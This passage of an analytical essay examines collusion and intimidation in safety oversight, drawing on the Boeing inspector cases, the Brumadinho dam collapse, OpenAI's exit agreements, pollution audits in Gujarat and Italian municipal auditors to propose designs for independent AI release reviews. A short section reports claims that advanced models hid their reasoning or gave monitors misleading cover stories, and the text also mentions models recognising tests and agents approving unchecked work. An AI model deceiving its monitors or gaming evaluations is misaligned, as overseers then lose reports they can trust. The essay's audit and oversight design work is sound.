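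These acts meet the baseline test for a threat. An inspector who expects to keep their job is worse off if they lose it for refusing, and they gain nothing by complying. The refused interview was a punishment for reporting pressure, so other employees could also learn from it what to expect if they did the same.

But the FAA found that in both cases the inspectors made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them. In terms of the "silver or lead" model, the threatened harm was smaller than the guilt or risk a false approval would have brought them. If the FAA had looked only for false certificates, it would have missed the pressure.

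Boeing later reorganised the inspectors' management to make them more independent. In 2024, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* concluded that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. The panel drew on more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that help decide furloughs. Some inspectors said their leaders had treated them differently after they raised concerns, or had reassigned them without their asking.

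These threats are hard to prove. A manager can give many reasons for a small pay rise, and an inspector may expect retaliation when nobody intends any. The panel also heard that ordinary technical arguments could feel like interference once they became heated. To tell real retaliation from perceived retaliation, an investigator would need to compare the careers of inspectors who had refused approvals with those of similar inspectors who hadn't.

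Boeing seems to have sometimes bypassed the inspectors and dealt with FAA managers instead. FAA staff told the panel about agreements between Boeing and those managers that overruled both the inspectors and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them. The managers may have had good technical reasons, but an inspector who expects the regulator to reverse a refusal has less reason to risk their career by refusing.

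Pressure seems to have continued after the reorganisation. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines against Boeing for a series of violations. In one, an employee pressured an inspector to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the inspector had decided that it didn't meet the standards. That was an attempt to get a false report. Whether it was a threat depends on what the inspector stood to lose, which the FAA's announcement doesn't describe.

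#### The alert that Boeing didn't fix

Another episode points more towards a shared interest. The 737 MAX has sensors that measure its angle to the oncoming air, and a cockpit alert is supposed to warn pilots when those sensors disagree. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which fewer than 20% had. After an internal review, Boeing decided that the fault didn't affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed that it could wait.

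Boeing didn't tell the FAA or the airlines that the alert didn't work. By October 2018, when a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, the company had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing alert had made the crew less aware of what was happening.

The House committee describes the representative as agreeing with the delay, not giving in to pressure. The representative was a Boeing employee and had an interest in keeping deliveries on schedule. But the agreement may also have been an honest judgement, since both Boeing and the FAA later argued that the alert wasn't critical to safety. There is no sign that Boeing paid for the agreement, so on this evidence it isn't collusion.

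Failing to report a fault is harder to excuse than judging it harmless, because an inspector who sincerely believes a fault is harmless still owes the regulator a report of it. According to AirInsight, the committee documented several cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA. Fear, loyalty and shared financial interest could each explain these failures, and we can't tell from a missing report which one was the cause.

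### Vale and TÜV SÜD at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. A year later, searchers had recovered 259 bodies, and 11 people were still missing. The mining company Vale owned the dam, and the German inspection firm TÜV SÜD had certified it as stable.

Brazilian prosecutors charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide. *Vale–Tüv Süd collusion said to have caused tragedy in Brumadinho* (Rodrigues, 2020) quotes a prosecutor who calls the arrangement collusion but says it was "based on retaliation and reward". In this account, auditors who resisted Vale's pressure lost contracts, while TÜV SÜD gave in and took on a leading role in managing the dam's risks.

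Much of the evidence for a threat concerns what happened to other inspectors. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reports the prosecutors' claim that Vale replaced Tractebel, which was reluctant to certify the dam, with a firm that was willing. Insurance Journal's *Brazil Miner Vale Fired Inspection Firm for Refusing to Certify Dam’s Safety* (2019) adds that the prosecutors said Vale had replaced external auditors for this reason more than once.

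Prosecutors also alleged that Vale executives pressed Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, to declare the dam stable "or risk losing the contract", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale*. Namba said in a deposition that he had felt "pressured" to certify the dam, Reuters reported. His statement supports the prosecutors' account, but he was under investigation and had a reason to blame Vale.

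Other facts suggest that TÜV SÜD took a more active part. According to a BBC report quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the firm's employees had known for about a year that the dam was at risk of liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. The safety level they calculated fell short of the official one. Investigators say the firm got round this by attaching conditions to the certificate, such as a ban on explosions nearby, which is an unusual condition for a mine. Finding this workaround took effort and ingenuity, and it allowed the firm to keep its client.

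Vale may have deceived the inspectors too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the company of hiding important information from its safety auditors and of using laboratory data it knew to be unreliable, according to NYU Law. It also accused Vale of removing auditors who might refuse a certificate. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. Vale and TÜV SÜD had discussed conflicting readings from the dam's instruments by email two days before the collapse, but Namba said that nobody told him about them until afterwards.

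These are mostly allegations, and a settlement doesn't test them in court. In its response to the charges, Vale said it was too early to conclude that anyone had knowingly taken the risk. TÜV SÜD has said that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report.

If the allegations are true, the baseline test gives different answers depending on where it starts. Before Vale dropped Tractebel, TÜV SÜD had no claim to Tractebel's work, so getting it was a gain. Once TÜV SÜD had the contract and expected to keep it, the prospect of losing it was a threat, and Vale's decision to drop Tractebel had shown that an inspector could lose the work by being strict.

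The answer may also differ between the firm and its engineer. TÜV SÜD earned the fees and might have gained from the arrangement overall, while Namba may have feared for his job and received nothing extra for signing. *Extortionary collusion* is probably the best description of the prosecutors' case, which combines a reward with a threat. To tell whether TÜV SÜD ended up better or worse off than its no-deal baseline, we would need to know what it expected to earn from Vale if it refused.

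Even a clear threat would not excuse an engineer for certifying the dam. On Wertheimer's account, a threat coerces someone only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. Losing a client is a real harm, but an engineer who believes that a dam may collapse on hundreds of people can reasonably be expected to accept that loss.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest AI example of a threat involves former staff. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

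Suppose an employee had earned equity worth $1 million, which they would keep if there were no exit agreement. If they refused to sign, they could lose all of it, and if they signed, they would only keep what they already had, so the agreement was a threat with no reward attached. If OpenAI had instead proposed to pay $100,000 in severance that it didn't owe, in return for the same promise, that would have been an offer.

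The predicted and moral baselines give the same result here, because employees expected to keep the equity they had earned and most people would say they had a right to it. Few people would take "vested" to mean that the company could still cancel the equity, although OpenAI's legal documents gave it that power and a lawyer could therefore argue that employees had never owned it outright.

Altman responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that the clause should never have been in its documents. OpenAI then released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. But a threat can work without being carried out, and nobody can count the criticisms people withheld before the policy changed.

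This was intimidation only in a broad sense, since the agreements covered criticism in general and OpenAI was not asking for a favourable verdict on a particular model. Many who signed had never reviewed a model. When safety staff signed, though, the effect could be much the same as suppressing a report. Outsiders often learn about weak reviews from former employees, and the agreements gave those employees a strong reason to say nothing.

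### Limits on what testers can publish

Outside testers also accept limits on what they can say, such as OpenAI's right to approve what they publish. Like the exit agreements, these limits can keep a bad result from the public. But the baseline is different, because a tester who has no agreement with OpenAI has no access and therefore no findings to publish. A limit the tester accepts beforehand is thus one of the terms of an offer.

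A limit on what reviewers can publish may be legitimate and still leave the public badly informed. A developer has good reasons to keep security details or instructions for making weapons out of print. If the restriction is public, readers at least know that a report may be incomplete. A public restriction is not a hidden side deal, as long as the developer uses it only for its stated purpose.

The danger comes after the tester has done the work. Suppose a tester spends three months on a study, and publishing it is worth 50 to them. The developer says it will approve the study only if the tester removes a criticism. If the developer would otherwise have approved the study, the tester's baseline is 50 and refusing leaves them with nothing, so the demand is a threat. If the study contains secrets that would have justified blocking it, the baseline is zero, and allowing an edited version is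 an offer.

Outsiders can seldom tell these two cases apart, because the evidence is in the removed material. Apollo's terms help because they don't let OpenAI remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Someone other than the developer still has to judge whether the material it removes is confidential.

Publication limits can also stop a tester from reporting a threat. The weaker supervisor in Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model needs a way to send a message that the other party cannot block or punish. A tester who needs the developer's permission to report that the developer threatened to end its access has no such channel. Transluce's right to take disagreements to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closer to one, though that committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company.

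These terms show how a developer could put pressure on a tester. They are not evidence that any developer has done so.

### Staff who fear unreleased models

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described growing alarm about the companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted them to stop training new ones.

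Part of the concern was that, according to sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading "cover story". That would be an AI system deceiving its overseer, which is a separate problem from an employer putting pressure on its staff.

Several employees also thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety. These complaints are serious, but they describe a disagreement and a prediction about future decisions. An employee can lose an argument about a release without being threatened, as OpenAI's testers did over GPT-4o.

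OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. That delay is some evidence that safety concerns can prevail, but it doesn't show how either company treats the people who raise them.

To apply the baseline test, we need to know what an employee would lose by objecting, but the concerns Mills reports are about the models and the executives' priorities, not punishment. The sources' anonymity doesn't show whether they feared retaliation, because people also talk to journalists anonymously when they have signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement or don't want to embarrass their colleagues.

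It would also help to know how many of the sources helped approve releases. A worried engineer on another team is not a supervisor in the model's sense, and pressure on that engineer might never affect a safety report. Evidence of intimidation would look more like the findings at Boeing. For example, a reviewer might be reassigned against their will or lose a promotion soon after refusing to approve a release.

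## Deciding who appoints the reviewer and what evidence counts

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can reward leniency by renewing the contract or punish strictness by ending it. Whoever designs the review can take the renewal decision away from the developer without first finding out which is happening. They also have to decide who pays the reviewer, whether the pay depends on the result, how long the appointment lasts and who rechecks the work.

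### Five choices

If a board or regulator selects the reviewer, the developer can't offer the job as a reward or threaten to give it to someone more lenient. This weakens both collusion and the developer's pressure on the reviewer. But the developer also can't replace a reviewer who demands a favour, so extortion by the reviewer becomes easier unless another rule limits it.

A developer that pays the reviewer directly can hide a bonus in the fee or withhold the fee. Paying reviewers from a common fund makes both harder, so it also weakens collusion and pressure. It achieves little if the developer still selects the reviewer, because the developer can then use the appointment itself as a reward.

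A ban on **fees that depend on the verdict** mainly weakens collusion. It stops a contract from paying more for a pass than for a fail, but it doesn't protect a reviewer who is afraid of losing next year's work. Paying for accuracy works against both collusion and extortion. If a second team repeats some of the tests and the reviewer earns more when the results agree, a false report costs the reviewer money whether it was made in return for a favour or under threat.

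The **length of the appointment** affects both extortion and collusion. A fixed term that the developer can neither renew nor cut short prevents it from using renewal as a reward or a threat. But during a long term, reviewers may gradually adopt the developer's way of thinking. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that agencies often rotate staff to prevent this "cognitive capture", which can happen without a deal or a threat.

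**Rechecking the work** also weakens both, because it makes a false report riskier for the reviewer, whatever the motive. It also gives an honest developer a way to disprove a false charge, much like the factory's right of appeal. But a reviewer with more to lose from a false report may face worse threats, as better-paid Italian politicians seem to have.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed most of them at once. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent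 a report to the plant and the regulator.

Under the old system, the regulator thought audit reports too unreliable to use and barely read them, even though the rules included safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Many auditors apparently weren't doing the work, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

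The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average payment per audit was still 45,000.

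Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

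Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. A plant gains nothing when an auditor overstates its pollution, so these auditors probably wrote down a safe number without measuring anything. Some of the false reporting may have come from cheap, careless audits that plant owners were happy to buy.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. For particulates, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell there.

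Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could have bribed the auditor it was assigned. Rechecks alone would have had little effect, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still have won more business. The fixed fee also limited extortion, since an auditor the plant couldn't dismiss might otherwise have demanded a large payment for not filing a bad report.

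### Municipal auditors in Italy

A reform in Italy came closer to changing only who selects the auditor. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied the accountants who review and advise on municipal budgets. Mayors, who control a majority on the local council, used to choose these auditors for a three-year term and could reappoint them once. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw from a list of qualified accountants.

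Each municipality switched when its auditor's term ended, which happened at different times between late 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare municipalities that had switched with those that hadn't yet.

The draw cut the share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited from 31% to less than 1%, and the share reappointed for a second term from 57% to 1%. Municipalities' net budget surpluses grew by 8% and their spending on debt repayment by 9%, without cuts to services. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, apparently because municipalities taxed more of the property that had previously gone untaxed.

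The reform didn't change the national rules on auditors' pay, so higher pay can't explain these results. But healthier budgets are only indirect evidence of honest auditing, because an Italian auditor might have improved a town's finances just by giving better advice on collecting taxes. The researchers in Gujarat had more direct evidence because they could compare each report with a second measurement.

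The reform also proved hard to defend. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

### Why the studies can't separate collusion from pressure

Both reforms took away something that could serve as a reward or a threat, depending on what the auditor expected. In Italy, it was reappointment, and Vannutelli finds that the reform had a stronger effect where the previous auditor was in a first term and could have been reappointed. This suggests that reappointment mattered, but it doesn't show whether auditors saw it as a prize or as something they already had.

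To apply the baseline test, we would need to know how likely reappointment would have been if the mayor had not cared about leniency. We can't use the actual reappointment rate of 57% for this, because it already includes the effect of any favours and threats.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari interpret both reforms as giving auditors more bargaining power, which can help the principal in their model. That is reasonable, but other explanations also fit. The Gujarat experiment raised pay and introduced rechecks, both of which should reduce ordinary collusion. The Italian reform brought in thousands of new auditors and sent them to towns where they knew nobody. Municipalities that still had auditors chosen by their mayors also improved if a nearby municipality had switched, by about 60% as much as those that switched. A change in their own auditors' bargaining power can't explain that improvement.

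A different experiment could separate the effect of threats from the effect of favours. Researchers could guarantee some auditors, but not others, equivalent work elsewhere if a client dropped them. This would remove most of the threat but leave the client free to offer extra favours. If false reports fell sharply among the auditors with the guarantee, fear of losing work was probably the main cause.

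### Rules for AI audits

In AI, the developer usually still chooses the auditor. In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and it went further than either by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but whether it pays and how much may not depend on the audit's results.

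The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules forbid the most obvious form of collusion, a fee that depends on the result, but do much less about pressure. The developer selects the auditor and can choose another the following year. The Act does not require auditor rotation or a second team to recheck the work. Publication at least makes a change of auditor easier to notice.

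The audit also covers only whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including publishing a safety framework and following it. An honest auditor could therefore give a good report to a developer that follows a weak framework. Because the audit is annual, it may take place months after a release.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | Italy, after the reform | Illinois, from 2028 |
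|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Ministry offices, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The municipality, within national limits | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the result? | Yes, in practice | No, only on accuracy | No | No |
| How long is the appointment? | Up to three years in a row | One year at a time | Three years | One year, with no limit on renewal |
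| Who rechecks the work? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | The national Court of Auditors | The Act requires nobody to |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a release review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after they go on the market. Signing is voluntary, but authorities presume that a developer complying with the code also complies with the EU's AI Act. When the paper appeared in January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

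The duty applies only as far as a developer can find qualified evaluators. That is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that doesn't want an evaluator has little reason to search hard for one. It is also unclear how much independence the EU rules require. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people read the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors.

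#### AVERI's proposals

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI is a non-profit that wants to make audits of frontier AI "effective and universal", as its co-founder Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. These organisations could gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know the present arrangements better than most.

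Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and would have everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. They recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also say an audit firm should avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic with so few frontier developers.

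The paper's proposals on payment go further than the Illinois law. Because a fixed fee still leaves auditors dependent on the developer for future work, Brundage and colleagues suggest the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-risk work. They don't choose among these because there is little evidence on how well each works. An insurer would want an accurate estimate of the losses it might have to cover, but would have less reason to care about harms its policy excludes.

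They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, or give a second auditor the same access to repeat the audit. They would fill much of its board with people from outside both the AI and auditing industries to make the body harder to capture.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) instead recommends an internal audit team led by a chief audit executive, with outsiders doing some of the work. Such a team could see more confidential material than most outsiders, but the company would still select and pay the team's leader. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to suffice by itself.

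### Are there enough auditors for random assignment?

Italy has more than 150,000 accountants qualified to audit, and almost 14,000 new auditors joined the municipal list after the reform. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new scheme than it could use.

AI has far fewer independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models, many of them in government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do rigorous assessments.

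There are also few frontier developers to audit, so the shortage is less severe than it appears from these figures. But a random draw from a short list has limited effect. If six organisations can lead an audit and three have conflicts of interest with a developer, each of the other three would audit that developer about once every three years. They would still want to stay on good terms with it, especially if it controlled their access to new models between audits.

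Specialisation further shortens the list of suitable auditors. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A draw that ignored specialisation could assign an auditor who is independent but poorly qualified. In Italy, Vannutelli reports larger improvements under more expert auditors.

There probably aren't enough organisations to assign every full audit at random. A regulator could still choose the auditor itself, so that the developer doesn't control the choice. It could assign smaller tasks at random, such as repeating a few tests. University researchers could do many of these tasks with some extra training, and Brundage and colleagues see them as a promising source of auditors.

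### Hardening the evidence

Appointment rules give a reviewer fewer reasons to file a false report, and harder evidence makes a false report more difficult to write. The hardness of evidence depends on who can alter it. A reviewer can't forge logs that test software sends straight to the regulator, but if the logs pass only through the developer and the reviewer, the two could alter them together, just as an officer and a drunk driver could swap a blood sample.

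Complete logs are the best starting point. They did more than penalties to stop Cahyono's AI agents from approving unchecked work. But a developer can still hide evidence without forging any, for example by running a test five times and handing over only the best run.

The remedy is *pre-registration*, in which the reviewer records the tests, the number of runs and the pass marks before seeing any results. If the plan lists five runs and the file contains one, anyone can see that four are missing. Pre-registration also makes it harder to lower a pass mark after a model has failed.

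**Reruns by a second party** can expose a false result, as those by college staff did in Gujarat. Reruns are harder to interpret with AI systems, which may respond differently each time. If a model fails a task 10% of the time and two honest teams each test it 50 times, one could easily see three failures and the other eight. The teams need to agree beforehand how large a difference would be suspicious, and run enough trials to detect it.

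A rerun also can't correct for a model that recognises the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to train on an auditor's tests, and that auditors add marker text to the tests so they can later check whether a model has seen them. Auditors should also confirm that the system they tested is the one the developer releases.

**Expert judgement** is soft evidence because an expert can usually defend more than one conclusion. A reviewer can harden it by having several experts read the same file and each record a probability before talking to each other or the developer. An expert who later changes an estimate should have to name the evidence that changed it. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement would make it less likely that one auditor had slanted the verdict, though all of them could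 share the same mistake.

**Staff surveys** are weaker evidence still, since respondents may have a stake in the answer. METR's criticisms of the Anthropic survey suggest some improvements. An outside organisation could run the survey and ask for probabilities instead of broad categories. It could follow up with a random sample of all respondents, including those who gave reassuring answers, and publish the original answers alongside any revisions. Even then, a survey would show only what staff believed, so it shouldn't decide a release when a direct test is possible.

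No current method can guarantee that an auditor has seen everything. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that the top two aren't yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. Ruling it out is difficult because a developer can make an important change, such as switching off a safety feature, with little visible effort.

### A design for one release review

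Suppose a developer wants to release a new coding agent in June, and a regulator has the power to require a review. The sums and numbers here are invented, but the review could work like this:

1. In February, the developer pays $2 million into a fund that the regulator runs. The regulator rules out reviewers who have shares in the developer or have recently worked for it, then chooses a lead reviewer from the rest, by lot if at least five remain.
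2. The appointment lasts two years, covers later updates to the agent, and can't be renewed. Only the regulator can end it early, and only for misconduct. The developer must give the reviewer access to its new models throughout, whatever the first report says.
3. The reviewer gives the regulator a list of 40 tests with their pass marks, and identifies five that would each be enough to block the release.
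4. The test software sends every log to the reviewer and the regulator at the same time. The coding agent can't edit the software or the logs.
5. Three experts separately estimate the chance of serious harm, and the regulator stores their answers before they discuss them.
6. The developer gets two weeks to correct factual errors in writing. Its comments stay attached to the report, which then goes to the regulator and the developer's board on the same day.
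7. Before the release, a second team that hasn't seen the results repeats all five critical tests and seven of the other 35, chosen at random.

The last step repeats every critical test because a single false result could decide the release, and a 20% random sample would probably miss it. If the reviewer falsified one of the 35 ordinary results, the second team would have a 20% chance of repeating that test. Random rechecks work better against habitual false reporting. The chance of repeating at least one falsified test is about 50% if there are three and about 93% if there are ten.

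The reviewer's fee is the same for a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. The fund holds back a fifth of it until the second team has finished, then pays that part if the two sets of results agree within a margin set beforehand. If the review is inconclusive, a different team does any further testing, so the first reviewer has nothing to gain by leaving out good evidence.

This design would cost more and take longer than the quick outside tests that some models now receive, and the regulator could itself become too friendly with the industry. Illinois doesn't require most of these steps, but a developer could adopt many of them voluntarily, for example by hiring whichever auditor an independent body chooses.

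The regulator should watch for signs that the review is failing:

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Scores cluster just inside the pass marks, but the second team's don't | The reviewer invented results or skipped tests, as in Gujarat | Repeat all the tests |
| Disagreements between the teams nearly always favour the developer | Collusion, intimidation or a shared interest | What the reviewer stood to gain or lose |
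| The second team can't reproduce reported failures | Error, framing or an attempt at extortion | Whether the reviewer asked the developer for anything |
| Experts become less worried after meeting the developer | New evidence, persuasion or pressure | What they learned between the two estimates |
| Reviewers often refuse to work on one developer's models | Fear of that developer, or a fee that is too low | Whether they accept similar work elsewhere |
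| Reviewers join the developer soon after favourable reports | A delayed reward | Whether strict reviewers get similar offers |

None of these signs is proof. In Italy, about 20% of the auditors whose names came up first turned the job down, and the best predictor of a refusal was how far away they lived.

A review could also be failing without any warning signs if both teams miss the same faults. The regulator can test for this by occasionally having the developer's engineers plant a known fault in a copy of the system without telling the reviewers. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. If the reviewers miss the planted fault, the regulator learns that the review is weak without waiting for a real fault to cause harm.

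## Deciding whom to reward, punish and protect

Independent appointments and harder evidence prevent some side deals and threats, but not all, and usually only the two parties know what happened. A reviewer who was threatened lost something and has a reason to tell the regulator if it is safe, while one who took a reward for a lenient report gained from the deal and has good reason to keep quiet. In extortionary collusion, the reviewer has mixed motives, because giving in to a threat left them with a grievance but also a false report to hide.

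### Punishing only one side

Many countries punish both the person who pays a bribe and the official who takes it. Basu argues that this makes them "partners in crime", since neither can expose the other without confessing. For harassment bribes, Basu would put the whole punishment on the official. Where the law now fines each side 100, he would fine the official 200 and the payer nothing, and make the official return the bribe. Once the payer has the tax refund or customs clearance, they gain by exposing the official, and an official who foresees this won't ask for money. The law has to grant the immunity in advance, because a surprise pardon can't deter a demand that an official has already made.

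Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013), in *Letting the Briber Go Free*, tested the idea on 360 students in Hyderabad. Half played officials and half played citizens entitled to a service. If the official asked for nothing, both earned 500 rupees. Officials could demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees, and citizens who refused ended up with 50. Those who paid could then report the bribe, which raised the chance that the authorities would discover it from 5% to 40%.

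Citizens chose to pay the bribe and report it in 25% of their decisions when both sides faced a fine, and in 59% when only the official faced one and the citizen got the bribe back. The share of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 38% (17 of 45) to 24% (11 of 45), a drop that could be chance with so few officials.

In another version, an official who escaped conviction after a report could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen. Officials gained nothing by retaliating, yet 44% did. The share demanding bribes went back up to 38%. Legal immunity is therefore much less useful to people who still have to deal with the official afterwards.

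Basu, Basu and Cordella (2016), in *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control*, add that the two sides can adjust the size of the bribe. In their model, one-sided punishment ends bribery only if reporting takes little time and trouble and the stakes are low. As a simplified example, suppose a report leads to a conviction 40% of the time, and a convicted official returns the bribe to the citizen and pays a fine of 300. If the citizen values the time and trouble of reporting at 30, a bribe below 75 isn't worth reporting, because 40% of 75 is 30. The official can therefore demand 70 without the citizen having a reason to report it.

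If reporting costs nothing, the citizen reports every bribe. The official then keeps the money 60% of the time and pays the fine 40% of the time, so only a bribe above 200 is worth taking. Bribery ends unless the service is valuable enough for someone to pay that much, and approval of a frontier AI model probably is that valuable.

One-sided punishment can make collusion worse. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu on bribes for undeserved favours, in which punishing only one side led to more corrupt exchanges. This is probably because a payer who can safely report the official can also make sure the official delivers the favour. For such bribes, Basu would still punish the payer, though much less than the official.

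A regulator of AI releases could give immunity to a developer that paid a reviewer to stop delaying its system, provided that a second team finds the system sound. But Basu expects people who deal repeatedly with the same officials to keep quiet, because they would lose the other officials' trust if they exposed one. Most developers are in that position because there are so few qualified reviewers.

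When the developer makes the threat, the reviewer needs immunity. A reviewer who signed a false report out of fear could escape punishment by withdrawing it before the release.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency offers guilty people a reduced penalty for confessing, but they may still gain more by staying silent. Suppose a reviewer and a developer would each lose 100 if the regulator discovered their deal, and the chance of discovery is 20%. Each then expects to lose 20 on average by staying silent. If the first to confess faces no penalty, the reviewer avoids that expected loss by confessing but gives up future favours from the developer. Those favours are worth perhaps 40, so the reviewer keeps quiet.

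Now suppose the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the developer will confess. The reviewer's expected loss from staying silent is then 60, which is more than the favours are worth, so the reviewer should confess first. Leniency works by giving each party a reason to distrust the other. It does little if the two trust each other and nobody else is likely to find out.

The United States and the European Union use leniency to break up cartels. Italy offered members of the Mafia shorter sentences and protection in return for information, which led to a mass trial in the late 1980s. The informants were guilty, but they also needed protection because they were in danger.

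An honest developer who has refused to pay an extortionist has nothing to confess, so leniency gives it no new reason to come forward. Leniency is more useful in extortionary collusion, where the victim has helped to produce a false report. However, the party who made the threat could confess first and go free. Cartel leniency programmes on both sides of the Atlantic deal with this by denying full immunity to a firm that coerced others into joining.

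A principal can go further and pay the supervisor for whistle-blowing. In *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2015), the supervised party knows something that the supervisor doesn't, and has to reveal some of it to negotiate a side deal. The principal promises to reward the supervisor for passing this information on. In AI oversight, a developer that asked a reviewer to overlook a fault would reveal that the fault existed, and the reviewer could earn more by reporting it than by hiding it. A sensible developer would therefore never ask, and the principal would never have to pay the reward.

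But the reward also lets the supervisor blackmail an honest party by threatening to report a deal that never happened. Felli and Hortala-Vallve propose letting the supervised party report the threat. They show that, with carefully chosen rewards, this doesn't enable further blackmail, and the principal prevents both collusion and blackmail at no cost. Their result is more hopeful than that of Khalil and colleagues, but it depends on the supervisor learning something from the negotiation, and a reviewer who has already found the fault learns nothing new.

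### Appeals against a false report

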